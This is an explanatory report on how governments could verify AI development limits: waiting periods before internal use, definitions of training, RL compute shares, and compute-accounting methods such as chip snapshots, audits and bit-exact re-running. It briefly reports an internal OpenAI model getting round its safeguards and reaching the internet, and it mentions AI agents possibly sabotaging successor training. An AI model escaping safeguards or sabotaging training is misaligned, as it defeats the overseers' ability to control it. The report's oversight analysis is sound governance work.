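Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its models today determines which models it can sell later, and how soon. Even a regulator who cares only about public products therefore has a reason to examine internal use. Kwon and Casper also point out that product law often applies well before a sale. Drug makers, for example, have to send the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Stix and colleagues found that rules for biological agents, new chemicals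 and new pesticides often limit who within an organisation may handle the material.

In 2025 much of this was a forecast. By November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The concern had also spread beyond AI safety researchers. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), published in October by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

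### Amodei's waiting period

In June Amodei had asked for a power to block releases. By the end of November he wanted the government to be able to block internal training and deployment of frontier models too, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He also proposed a legal requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

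Amodei doesn't think AI can yet build its successor without human involvement, but he thinks it may soon. Companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and he didn't want to ban all of that. His waiting period was meant to distinguish such routine help from a model that designs the next one by itself.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei called this an experiment and said the company might lengthen the period. The Straits Times pointed out that this is much shorter than the wait he recommends for everyone.

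In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models they had trained at least nine months earlier.

### What a verifier would have to observe

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, and the law makes it wait 60 days, until 30 April, before using the model for AI research. To check compliance, a verifier has to know that the model exists, that it is significantly more capable than the last one, and that training finished on 1 March. The verifier also has to know that nobody used the model for AI research before 30 April.

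Outsiders can't see any of this. The company could say it finished in February, or describe a much better model as a minor update. Even an honest company might struggle to name a date because, as Kwon and Casper note, companies can keep changing internal models without the fixed versions that customers expect.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a waiting period for each checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that starts when an auditor receives a hash of it from the company. A hash is a short string calculated from the exact weights. Changing even one weight would change the string, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. During the wait, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. The company could continue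 training the same weights in the meantime, because a ban on further training would give it a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

This stops a company from backdating a model, but the auditor still doesn't know about checkpoints that the company never filed.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but would also bar any model from helping to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. If the company in the example released its model on 1 May, it could use the model for AI research from 30 July, but it could never do so without releasing the model.

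Patel's version starts the waiting period at a model's public release, so anyone can work out when research with it may begin, and the company would gain nothing by lying about when training ended. The public can also test what the model can do. If an employee leaked a log of AI research done with a model that had no public version, the log would be strong evidence of a violation. Under Amodei's rule, the same log would prove little until someone had also established when training finished.

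| What the verifier must establish | Amodei's waiting period | Patel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| When the waiting period began | Company records, or a hash filed with an auditor | The date of public release |
| How capable the model is | Tests by the company or an auditor | Tests by anyone with an account, though safeguards may hide some abilities |
| Whether the internal model matches the public one | Not needed | Weights and training records inside the company |
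| Whether staff used it for research too early | Internal logs and a full account of the company's computing | The same |

Checking that the public model matches the internal one could be difficult. Patel would let companies add safeguards to the public version and even train it to refuse advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public. Those two share one underlying model, but a customer can't confirm that by asking Fable questions. A company could release a weaker model and claim it was the public version of the one its researchers used. An auditor could compare hashes if the weights were identical, but if the company had fine-tuned the public version to refuse more requests, the hashes would differ and the auditor would need the training records.

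The law would also need to define public availability. Otherwise a company could technically release a model at a price nobody would pay, or limit each customer to a few requests a day.

Patel's amendment would make a release halt also restrict AI research inside the company. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models, but under its own 14-day rule it could use an unreleased model for AI research from the fifteenth day. Under Patel's rule it would first have to release the model and wait another 90 days. A government that blocked a model's release would therefore also block its use in building the next one, although inspectors would still have to check that the company obeyed.

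### Models too dangerous to release

An obvious objection to Patel's amendment is that some models may be too dangerous to release to the public. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI have come to doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe to release. A determined user might bypass a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. If the law made release a condition of further progress, companies would have a strong reason to release such a model anyway.

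Patel replies that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, he sees no reason to trust them to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model's training. His rule would only bar the company from using an unreleased model for AI research. The company could still withhold a model, or delay its release until its safeguards were ready.

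The case for regulating internal use is strong for loss of control but weaker for misuse. A model that does whatever its users ask could be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist but fairly safe in a laboratory, where the company knows who is using it. Patel says the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before recursive self-improvement. That isn't quite true, because a company that only uses its model internally doesn't have to defend it against millions of anonymous users.

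Ninety days without problems might also be weak evidence of safety. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's argument largely convincing and agreed that a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one, but doubted that a trouble-free release would show a model was safe for RSI. Patel's own concession adds to that doubt, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, its users will never see how the model behaves when it does that work with permission to change code and start training runs.

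Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project lists as one benefit of slowing American companies that competitors would have less capable American models to copy. Training the public version to refuse AI research would stop competitors from using it directly for that work, but they could still copy its other abilities.

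Patel would accept some of these drawbacks because he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a release takes safeguards, legal work and extra training, all of which slow a company's own research. Each new release might also provoke a public backlash if it threatened more jobs. As research speeds up, the same delay of a few months would leave public models further behind internal ones. His rule would give companies a reason to continue releasing models they might otherwise keep to themselves.

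### How much time a wait would buy

Critics of the waiting period also say it is too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading that the wait would be 14 days, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

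A waiting period before internal use of a new model doesn't stop research, because staff can keep using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing down.

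Lifland reports similar figures from the same forecasting model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout this period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only significantly better models would probably delay automation less.

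Lifland still welcomes the 14-day trial, partly because it lets a company practise working under such a rule, but he would prefer a longer wait. Another option is to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a government would ideally combine the two, because the cap would slow research immediately and the wait would have more effect in the long run. Companies would also gain more by cheating on a longer wait, so verification would have to be better.

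### Checking what a model is being used for

Both rules ban using a model for one purpose, and purpose is hard to check. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to speed up a program that loads data. The faster program might help with safety tests this week and the next training run a month later. Anthropic's promise covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so whether the request breaks it depends partly on what the engineer intended.

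Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job. For internal inference, the log would record which account made the request, which model answered, which chips it used and when, and any AI research jobs the model then started. An auditor could then trace a training experiment back to the model that launched it.

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They propose defining it broadly, so that work which helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not classified as capabilities research, which would make it riskier to mislabel a large project.

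The hash proposal avoids much of the problem by allowing only safety testing during the wait. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a faster data loader would help a later model, since the engineer shouldn't be using the new model for that job. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as a safety test, and the company couldn't use its best model for harmless work such as customer support. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use a particular checkpoint early.

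But logs are useful only if they are complete. A company could keep a clean record on its main system and run the new model for its researchers on chips that nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that, unless a company turns its chips off, inspectors need audited accounts of its computing to check almost any limit on AI research, including a delay on internal use. Under Patel's amendment, the public would know when a company may start using a model for research, but inspectors would have to account for the company's chips to know it hadn't started early.

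## Which computing counts as training

Even if inspectors can account for every chip a company owns, they still have to know which uses of those chips the law forbids. Under a training halt, that depends on what counts as training. Engineers use the word in several ways, and each gives inspectors something different to look for. It can mean only the first large run on general data, or anything that changes a model's weights. It may also include the experiments that lead up to a run, or having a model write text that it then learns from.

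### Anthropic's delayed run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. More than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of the teams that make models more capable, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

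Anthropic's delay applies to a single pretraining run. Customers kept access to its current models, and the company could still post-train the models it had. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

An outsider can confirm that the current models are still on sale, but not much else. Anthropic's chips would have been busy in December whether or not the run had started, because serving customers, post-training and experiments all use them. An outsider can't tell that the run is late, since only Anthropic knows when it planned to begin. The company has not named the model or given a public date for the new start, as Rojas notes, so the delay could end without anyone outside noticing.

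Readers of LessWrong raised the problem within hours in comments on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some new models, in which case it would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle.

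There are decent reasons to believe the company. More than a hundred people changed jobs as part of the same effort, and many of them would know if the run had gone ahead. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, who could compare the announcement with the company's records. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also mentions that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, so an outright lie might bring shareholder lawsuits. But the public still has only Anthropic's word for what its chips did. The same is true of OpenAI, which, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

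Even if Anthropic did exactly what it announced, the effect may be small. Lifland reported a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. The AI Futures Project expects a bigger effect from Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if the company keeps to it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. A company could lose much of its lead while dangerous models still arrive at nearly the same time as they would have otherwise, because its research continues and the delayed training run can use what its researchers learned in the meantime.

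### Training that consists largely of inference

If a law went further than Anthropic and also banned post-training, inspectors would have to deal with reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The training program picks a batch of problems, and the current model writes several attempts at each one. A checker scores the attempts, for example by running the code the model wrote. The program then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, sends the new weights to the chips that generate the attempts, and starts on the next batch. With 100 problems, eight attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write eight million tokens before a single update.

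One common method decides how much to learn from an attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem:

advantage ≈ (score − average score for that problem) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the chips did just as much work.

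Writing the attempts is inference, and it runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers. Gholipour and colleagues measured it at 49% of the time in an average training step, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70% to over 90%. The share depends heavily on how much the model writes. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% of computing resources with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% of the time with limits of 32,000 or more.

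Reinforcement learning still differs from ordinary service. The chips receive new weights after every update, and in the simplest set-up they all wait for the slowest attempt to finish before the update begins. In one step that *History Rhymes* describes, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the writing phase. Newer systems overlap the stages to avoid this idle time, which also makes the pattern less distinctive.

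Writing's share of the computing is quite different if inspectors count operations instead of time. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same figures to compare reinforcement learning and ordinary training on one scale. If the program trains on every attempt, writing accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%, even when it takes most of the time. If the program writes four attempts for each one it trains on, writing accounts for eight of every fourteen, or 57%.

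Scoring can add still more inference, because a second model often does the judging. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, therefore counts the computing for attempts, weight updates and feedback separately. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small model was trained to suggest ideas to a much larger one. For each problem, the small model made eight suggestions, and the large model tried each one 128 times. The program therefore generated 1,024 answers and called a judge 1,024 times before it calculated any gradient. Nearly all the computing went into running the large model, whose weights never changed.

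A rule that counted only the computing that changes weights would miss most of a training run in which a model spends most of its computing on attempting problems. A rule that also counted the attempts would require inspectors to know what each piece of inference was for. A company could have a model solve problems in March, log the work as ordinary use, and train another model on the best answers in May. It could even use answers that customers had paid for. Nobody monitoring the hardware while it generated those answers could have told that they would become training data.

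### How much of training is reinforcement learning

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, and the published figures don't establish how large reinforcement learning's share is at the frontier. In one low example, from *EngGPT2* (2026), all of post-training took about 4,000 of the model's roughly 250,000 training chip-hours, or 1.6%, while pretraining took 235,000. Measured in operations, post-training's share was about 0.6%, because the chips ran at well under 10% of their top speed during post-training, compared with 21% during pretraining.

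The share is probably larger in bigger projects. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates how best to split a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Small budgets were better used for more pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget.

A company can greatly improve its models without a new pretraining run. According to chip industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and the major gains of that period came from increased computing for reinforcement learning. A halt that covered only the pretraining of new models, like Anthropic's delay, would have allowed all of those releases.

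### The limits in Article IV

MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) avoids that gap by defining a training run broadly, as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. It lists pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as large searches in which a company trains many versions of a model to find the best settings.

Article IV generally bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but it sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, mainly because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could try to stop anyone from improving them much. The draft therefore treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a company couldn't avoid the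 stricter limit by calling the work pretraining.

Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP that stays within these limits, the operator must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training.

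This system is thorough for a run that the operator declares honestly, but deciding which computing to count is harder. The definition seems to include the attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning, since they are part of the process that optimises its weights. It is less clear whether it includes answers that the model wrote months earlier, or the computing done by a large model that helps to train a small one. These choices could decide whether a run is legal. For example, if a post-training run uses 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in total and trains on one attempt in four, an operator who left out the computing used to write the attempts would report about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is well under the limit.

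It is also hard to decide where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a company trains 200 small models at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. None of them needs approval, but together they use 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company was searching for the best settings for one model, the draft appears to treat the whole search as a single forbidden run. If 200 researchers were working on separate projects, all of the training is allowed. The chips would do much the same work in both cases, so inspectors would need to read the research plans or interview the staff to tell the cases apart. A company could also improve an old model through a series of fine-tuning jobs that each stay below 10^22 FLOP, and jobs that small are hard to detect.

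Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, which helps inspectors because a run occupies the chips for longer than its number of operations suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed, against 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 5% to 20%, a run of 10^23 FLOP would take 140,000 to 560,000 hours on one H100. That is one to five days on 5,000 chips, compared with 11 hours if they ran at half their top speed.

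### Experiments before the final run

Most of the computing that a company spends on research doesn't go into the final training runs of the models it releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of those runs, including their post-training, with each company's total spending on computing for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
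|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data (text that models generate to train other models), basic research, and models that the companies never released. The other 90% of OpenAI's spending could therefore include some large runs as well as small experiments. The figures measure money, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. All three shares are estimates with wide margins of error, and the one for OpenAI is two years old.

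Companies spend so much on experiments because a long pretraining run is expensive and might not work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits the money. A halt that stopped only final runs would let companies continue most of these experiments. When the halt ended, they could start with a better training recipe than the one they had put aside.

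A government could close that gap by banning all research computing and letting chips serve only outside customers, as in the AI Futures Project's temporary pause. Inspectors would have to check that the customers were real, but they would no longer have to sort experiments from final runs or decide which small runs belonged together.

| What the halt forbids | What it leaves running | What inspectors have to establish |
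|---|---|---|
| The next pretraining run | Post-training, experiments and all inference | When that run starts |
| Any computing that changes weights | Writing and scoring attempts for later training | Whether any chip is computing updates |
| Any training process above a FLOP limit | Smaller runs and ordinary inference | Which runs, and which inference, belong to the same process |
| All research computing | Service to outside customers | Who is making each request, and why |

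### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A fixed FLOP limit also weakens as researchers improve model design, training methods and data. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a developer could train a model within the limit that would have needed three times as many operations a year earlier.

They proposed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in November 2025. It was deliberately a little below the 3 × 10^24 that had gone into DeepSeek-V3, a model they considered near the state of the art that August. A year of progress at their rate would use up that margin, and a company could now train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the limit. To keep the permitted level of ability where it was, the technical body would have to lower the limit every year:

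| Years after the limit is set | Limit that allows the same ability | Time for 16 H100-equivalents to reach it at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 days |

The draft lets anyone own 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. After four years, a forbidden run on a cluster that size would take little more than a week, so registering the large data centres would no longer be enough to verify a halt.

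Progress may already be faster than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, says the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Falling costs partly reflect cheaper chips, however, as well as better algorithms. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this measures ability, not efficiency. If efficiency were also improving at twice the old pace, or ninefold a year, the limit would reach the bottom row of the table in two years instead of four.

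FLOP can also overstate a model's capability. Transformer notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

Scher and colleagues expected that the limit would need to change. Supervising medium-sized runs is partly meant to show the technical body how much ability a given amount of computing now produces, so that it can adjust the thresholds.

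Each reduction would also bring more ordinary work under the ban. Training EngGPT2 took about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and cost roughly €500,000. Under the draft's original limits, its developers would need approval to train it. If the technical body lowered the limit by two-thirds a year, training it would be illegal by the third year.

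## Counting chip-hours at known data centres

A limit on training is only useful if inspectors can show that a data centre full of busy chips stayed within it. They can't check every operation, so they would try to explain how the chips spent their time and see how much is left over. Researchers call this compute accounting, and it has four steps:

1. Count the chips at the site and multiply by the hours in the period, which gives the total chip-hours.
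2. Take the operator's record of jobs, which lists what each job computed, on which chips and for how long.
3. Check a sample of the jobs to see whether they happened as the operator described.
4. Subtract the hours that the confirmed jobs explain, and ask whether the rest could hold a forbidden run.

Compute accounting grew out of Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Scher and Thiergart (2024) and Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), each made it part of a wider plan. It covers only sites that inspectors know about, so chips at undeclared sites are a separate problem.

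### How large a gap could hide a run

To turn chip-hours into operations, inspectors can use a formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

operations = top speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) measured 40.5% for standard training software on eight H100s in *OPEN-1B*, and 26.6% on 48 H100s joined by a slow network. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations.

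Now take a site with one million H100-equivalents. In 30 days it has 720 million chip-hours, so a gap of about 10% in the operator's records could hold a run of 10^26 FLOP. Smaller runs need much smaller gaps:

| Size of forbidden run | Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Share of the site's 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 10% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 1% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 0.1% |
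| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 0.01% |

If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could accept fairly rough records. If they explained 95% of the chip-hours, 36 million would be left unexplained, about half of what the run needs. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to explain more than 99.9%, and ordinary breakdowns could account for the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses a failure rate of one per 50,000 chip-hours, taken from one of Meta's training runs. At that rate, a million chips would have about 14,400 failures in 30 days. If each failure put one chip out of use for two days, almost 700,000 chip-hours would be lost. Inspectors would then have to check that the chips listed as broken weren't training a model.

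A secret run also doesn't have to finish within a month. Spread over a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 0.8% of this site's time, and a run of 10^24 only 0.008%. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across months and sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that a customer could split its work between several cloud companies, which would have to share their records to detect the split.

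A regulator needs none of this arithmetic to see that a public service has closed, because an inspector's account will stop getting answers.

### Slow software or hidden work

The accounts also depend on how fast the chips really ran. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software.

Suppose an operator runs a lawful job and reports that it took 200 million chip-hours at 20% utilisation. If the job actually ran at 40%, it took only 100 million chip-hours. The other 100 million were free for something else, and would be more than enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

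Inspectors could close this loophole by allowing only the hours the job would have taken on well-tuned software. But then an honest operator with slow software would have 100 million hours it couldn't explain. Low utilisation is also normal when a model generates answers one token at a time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help operators tune their software, perhaps for a fee, since more efficient software would lower the operators' power bills. Inspectors could also compare the records with physical measurements, such as the current each chip draws.

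### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's plan relies on chips that store evidence of their work. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights, and that piece changes with every update. At random moments, on average once every ten days, software built into the chip would copy the chip's piece to storage and record a hash of it that the operator couldn't alter. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including the training data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the full weights.

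Inspectors would pick chips at random from an international directory of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to provide the matching weights and a transcript of the training run that produced them. An operator that had left a run out of its records would have to fake a transcript or refuse to provide one.

Inspecting randomly chosen chips works well for very large runs. A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP spread over a year would occupy some 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the company owns 100,000, each pick has about a 4% chance of finding one of them, and 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy only about 32 chips, and by the same formula inspectors would have to examine about 7,600 chips a year. Strictly, the formula covers runs that continue to twice the limit, because a snapshot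 taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock of ten million chips, about half the number *How to Catch a GPU* now counts.

The plan was meant for rules that allow some training, and a complete halt might simplify it. A chip that serves an existing model should hold the same weights in every snapshot, so inspectors could keep a hash of those weights on file and require an explanation for any others.

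The transcripts are harder to trust, because an operator could claim that a snapshot shows only the random weights a run started from, or report one long run as several short ones that each started where the last had stopped. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator. Operators could also commit to their training data before they know when a snapshot will happen. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during the run, so operators can commit to little of it beforehand.

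In 2023 Shavit knew of no method of checking transcripts that was provably hard to fool. Many chips already on the market also lacked the necessary security features. Since the same chips can run climate models and other non-AI software, some would have to stay exempt until inspectors could distinguish those uses from AI.

### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each layer could detect both false records and missing ones, so an operator that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

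| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of what each chip did | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips send one another | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips, with re-running of jobs | An estimate of total use, and a test of the declared jobs | Imprecise, and requires a data centre that both sides trust |
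| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know that a record is false | A small, loyal team might keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Answers that contradict the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't need the operator's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

The last three layers could begin soon, because they need no new equipment. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat, since tampering with chips or faking transcripts takes skilled people who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues expect operators could probably get round the first three layers until researchers make much more progress.

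Their plan is for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10^24 FLOP falls below that scale, since it needs only about 1,000 H100s for one month. They also think methods that observe chips from outside best suit agreements where a small undeclared share wouldn't matter much. Among a million chips, one part in a thousand is 1,000 chips, which would matter under MIRI's limit.

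### Re-running declared jobs

To test a declared job, inspectors would repeat part of it and compare the results. For a training run, they would load one checkpoint, process the recorded data and see whether they arrived at the next checkpoint. For inference, they would give the same model the same prompts. They would choose which parts to repeat at random, after the operator had handed over its records.

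The chance of catching a false record depends on how many records inspectors check:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^number checked

If one record in ten is false, about 30 checks give a 96% chance of finding a false one. Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that 3,200 checks give the same chance when only one record in a thousand is false. The total number of records hardly matters, so inspectors can check a huge service with little computation. Repeating 3,200 typical chatbot requests on a large model takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 at 40% utilisation can do in less than three hours.

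Inspectors need to estimate the share of chip-hours that an operator has reported falsely. If the operator put all its false hours into one enormous job, a random pick from a list of millions of jobs would almost never find it. Inspectors would have to make each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours.

An operator can also pass the test without doing all the work it claimed. Suppose a million customers ask the same question, and the operator computes one answer and sends everyone a copy. If it reports a million separate computations, every one that inspectors repeat will match the declared answer. The operator could also pad its code with calculations it never ran, or use a small model to predict what a large one would write. Baker and colleagues would limit duplicate jobs, examine the code for useless steps and require the operator to record intermediate results as well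 as answers. They consider padded code the hardest of these to detect.

#### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running a job requires its code, weights and data. Scher and Thiergart think a government might come to regard this material as being as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons, and no operator would simply hand it over.

The usual answer is a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and secure the chips to stop the operator from rigging the test. The operator would control the building's outside connections and supervise everyone who works there, so that the verifier couldn't take a copy of the model. The chips would repeat the chosen jobs, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart call such facilities "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building them among the tasks still to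 be done.

Inference also involves customers' secrets. Inspectors can repeat a request only if the prompt was kept, and some companies let customers require that it not be. Baker and colleagues suggest storing prompts for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own copies, or exempting small customers. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the text. Exempting small customers is riskier, because an operator could invent some to account for its hidden chip-hours.

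#### Why two honest runs can differ

Even an honest operator's results may not match the inspectors'. Computers round off after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. An AI chip performs trillions of additions a second and may group them differently from another chip, or from the same chip running other software. In training, each update builds on the last, so small differences grow.

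Inspectors could accept results that nearly match, but that would give a dishonest operator room to hide something in the difference. Making the results match exactly would be better, and two projects in 2026 tried to do this.

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, tested inference with standard software on several Nvidia chips. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same type of chip, the same weights and software, the same split of the model between chips, and the same number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few programs that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote software for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced how several types of Nvidia chip ran a small Qwen model, so inspectors might not need to trust the operator's brand of chip.

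Those experiments didn't cover training, where the backward pass often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Donaghy and colleagues therefore rewrote the training software to do every addition in a fixed order, and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s. Anyone can now repeat any step of that run on a different kind of chip, even an ordinary processor, and check whether the result exactly matches the published one.

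Training this way cost about five times as much as it would have with standard software. Few companies would accept that for a large run, although the team expects to reduce the cost. If inspectors use the same type of chip as the operator, results only need to repeat on that type of chip, not match across different hardware. Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer training software whose results repeat in this way, citing DeepSeek. The cost of exact checking may therefore depend on whether the verifier will use the operator's type of chip, which could contain a hidden flaw.

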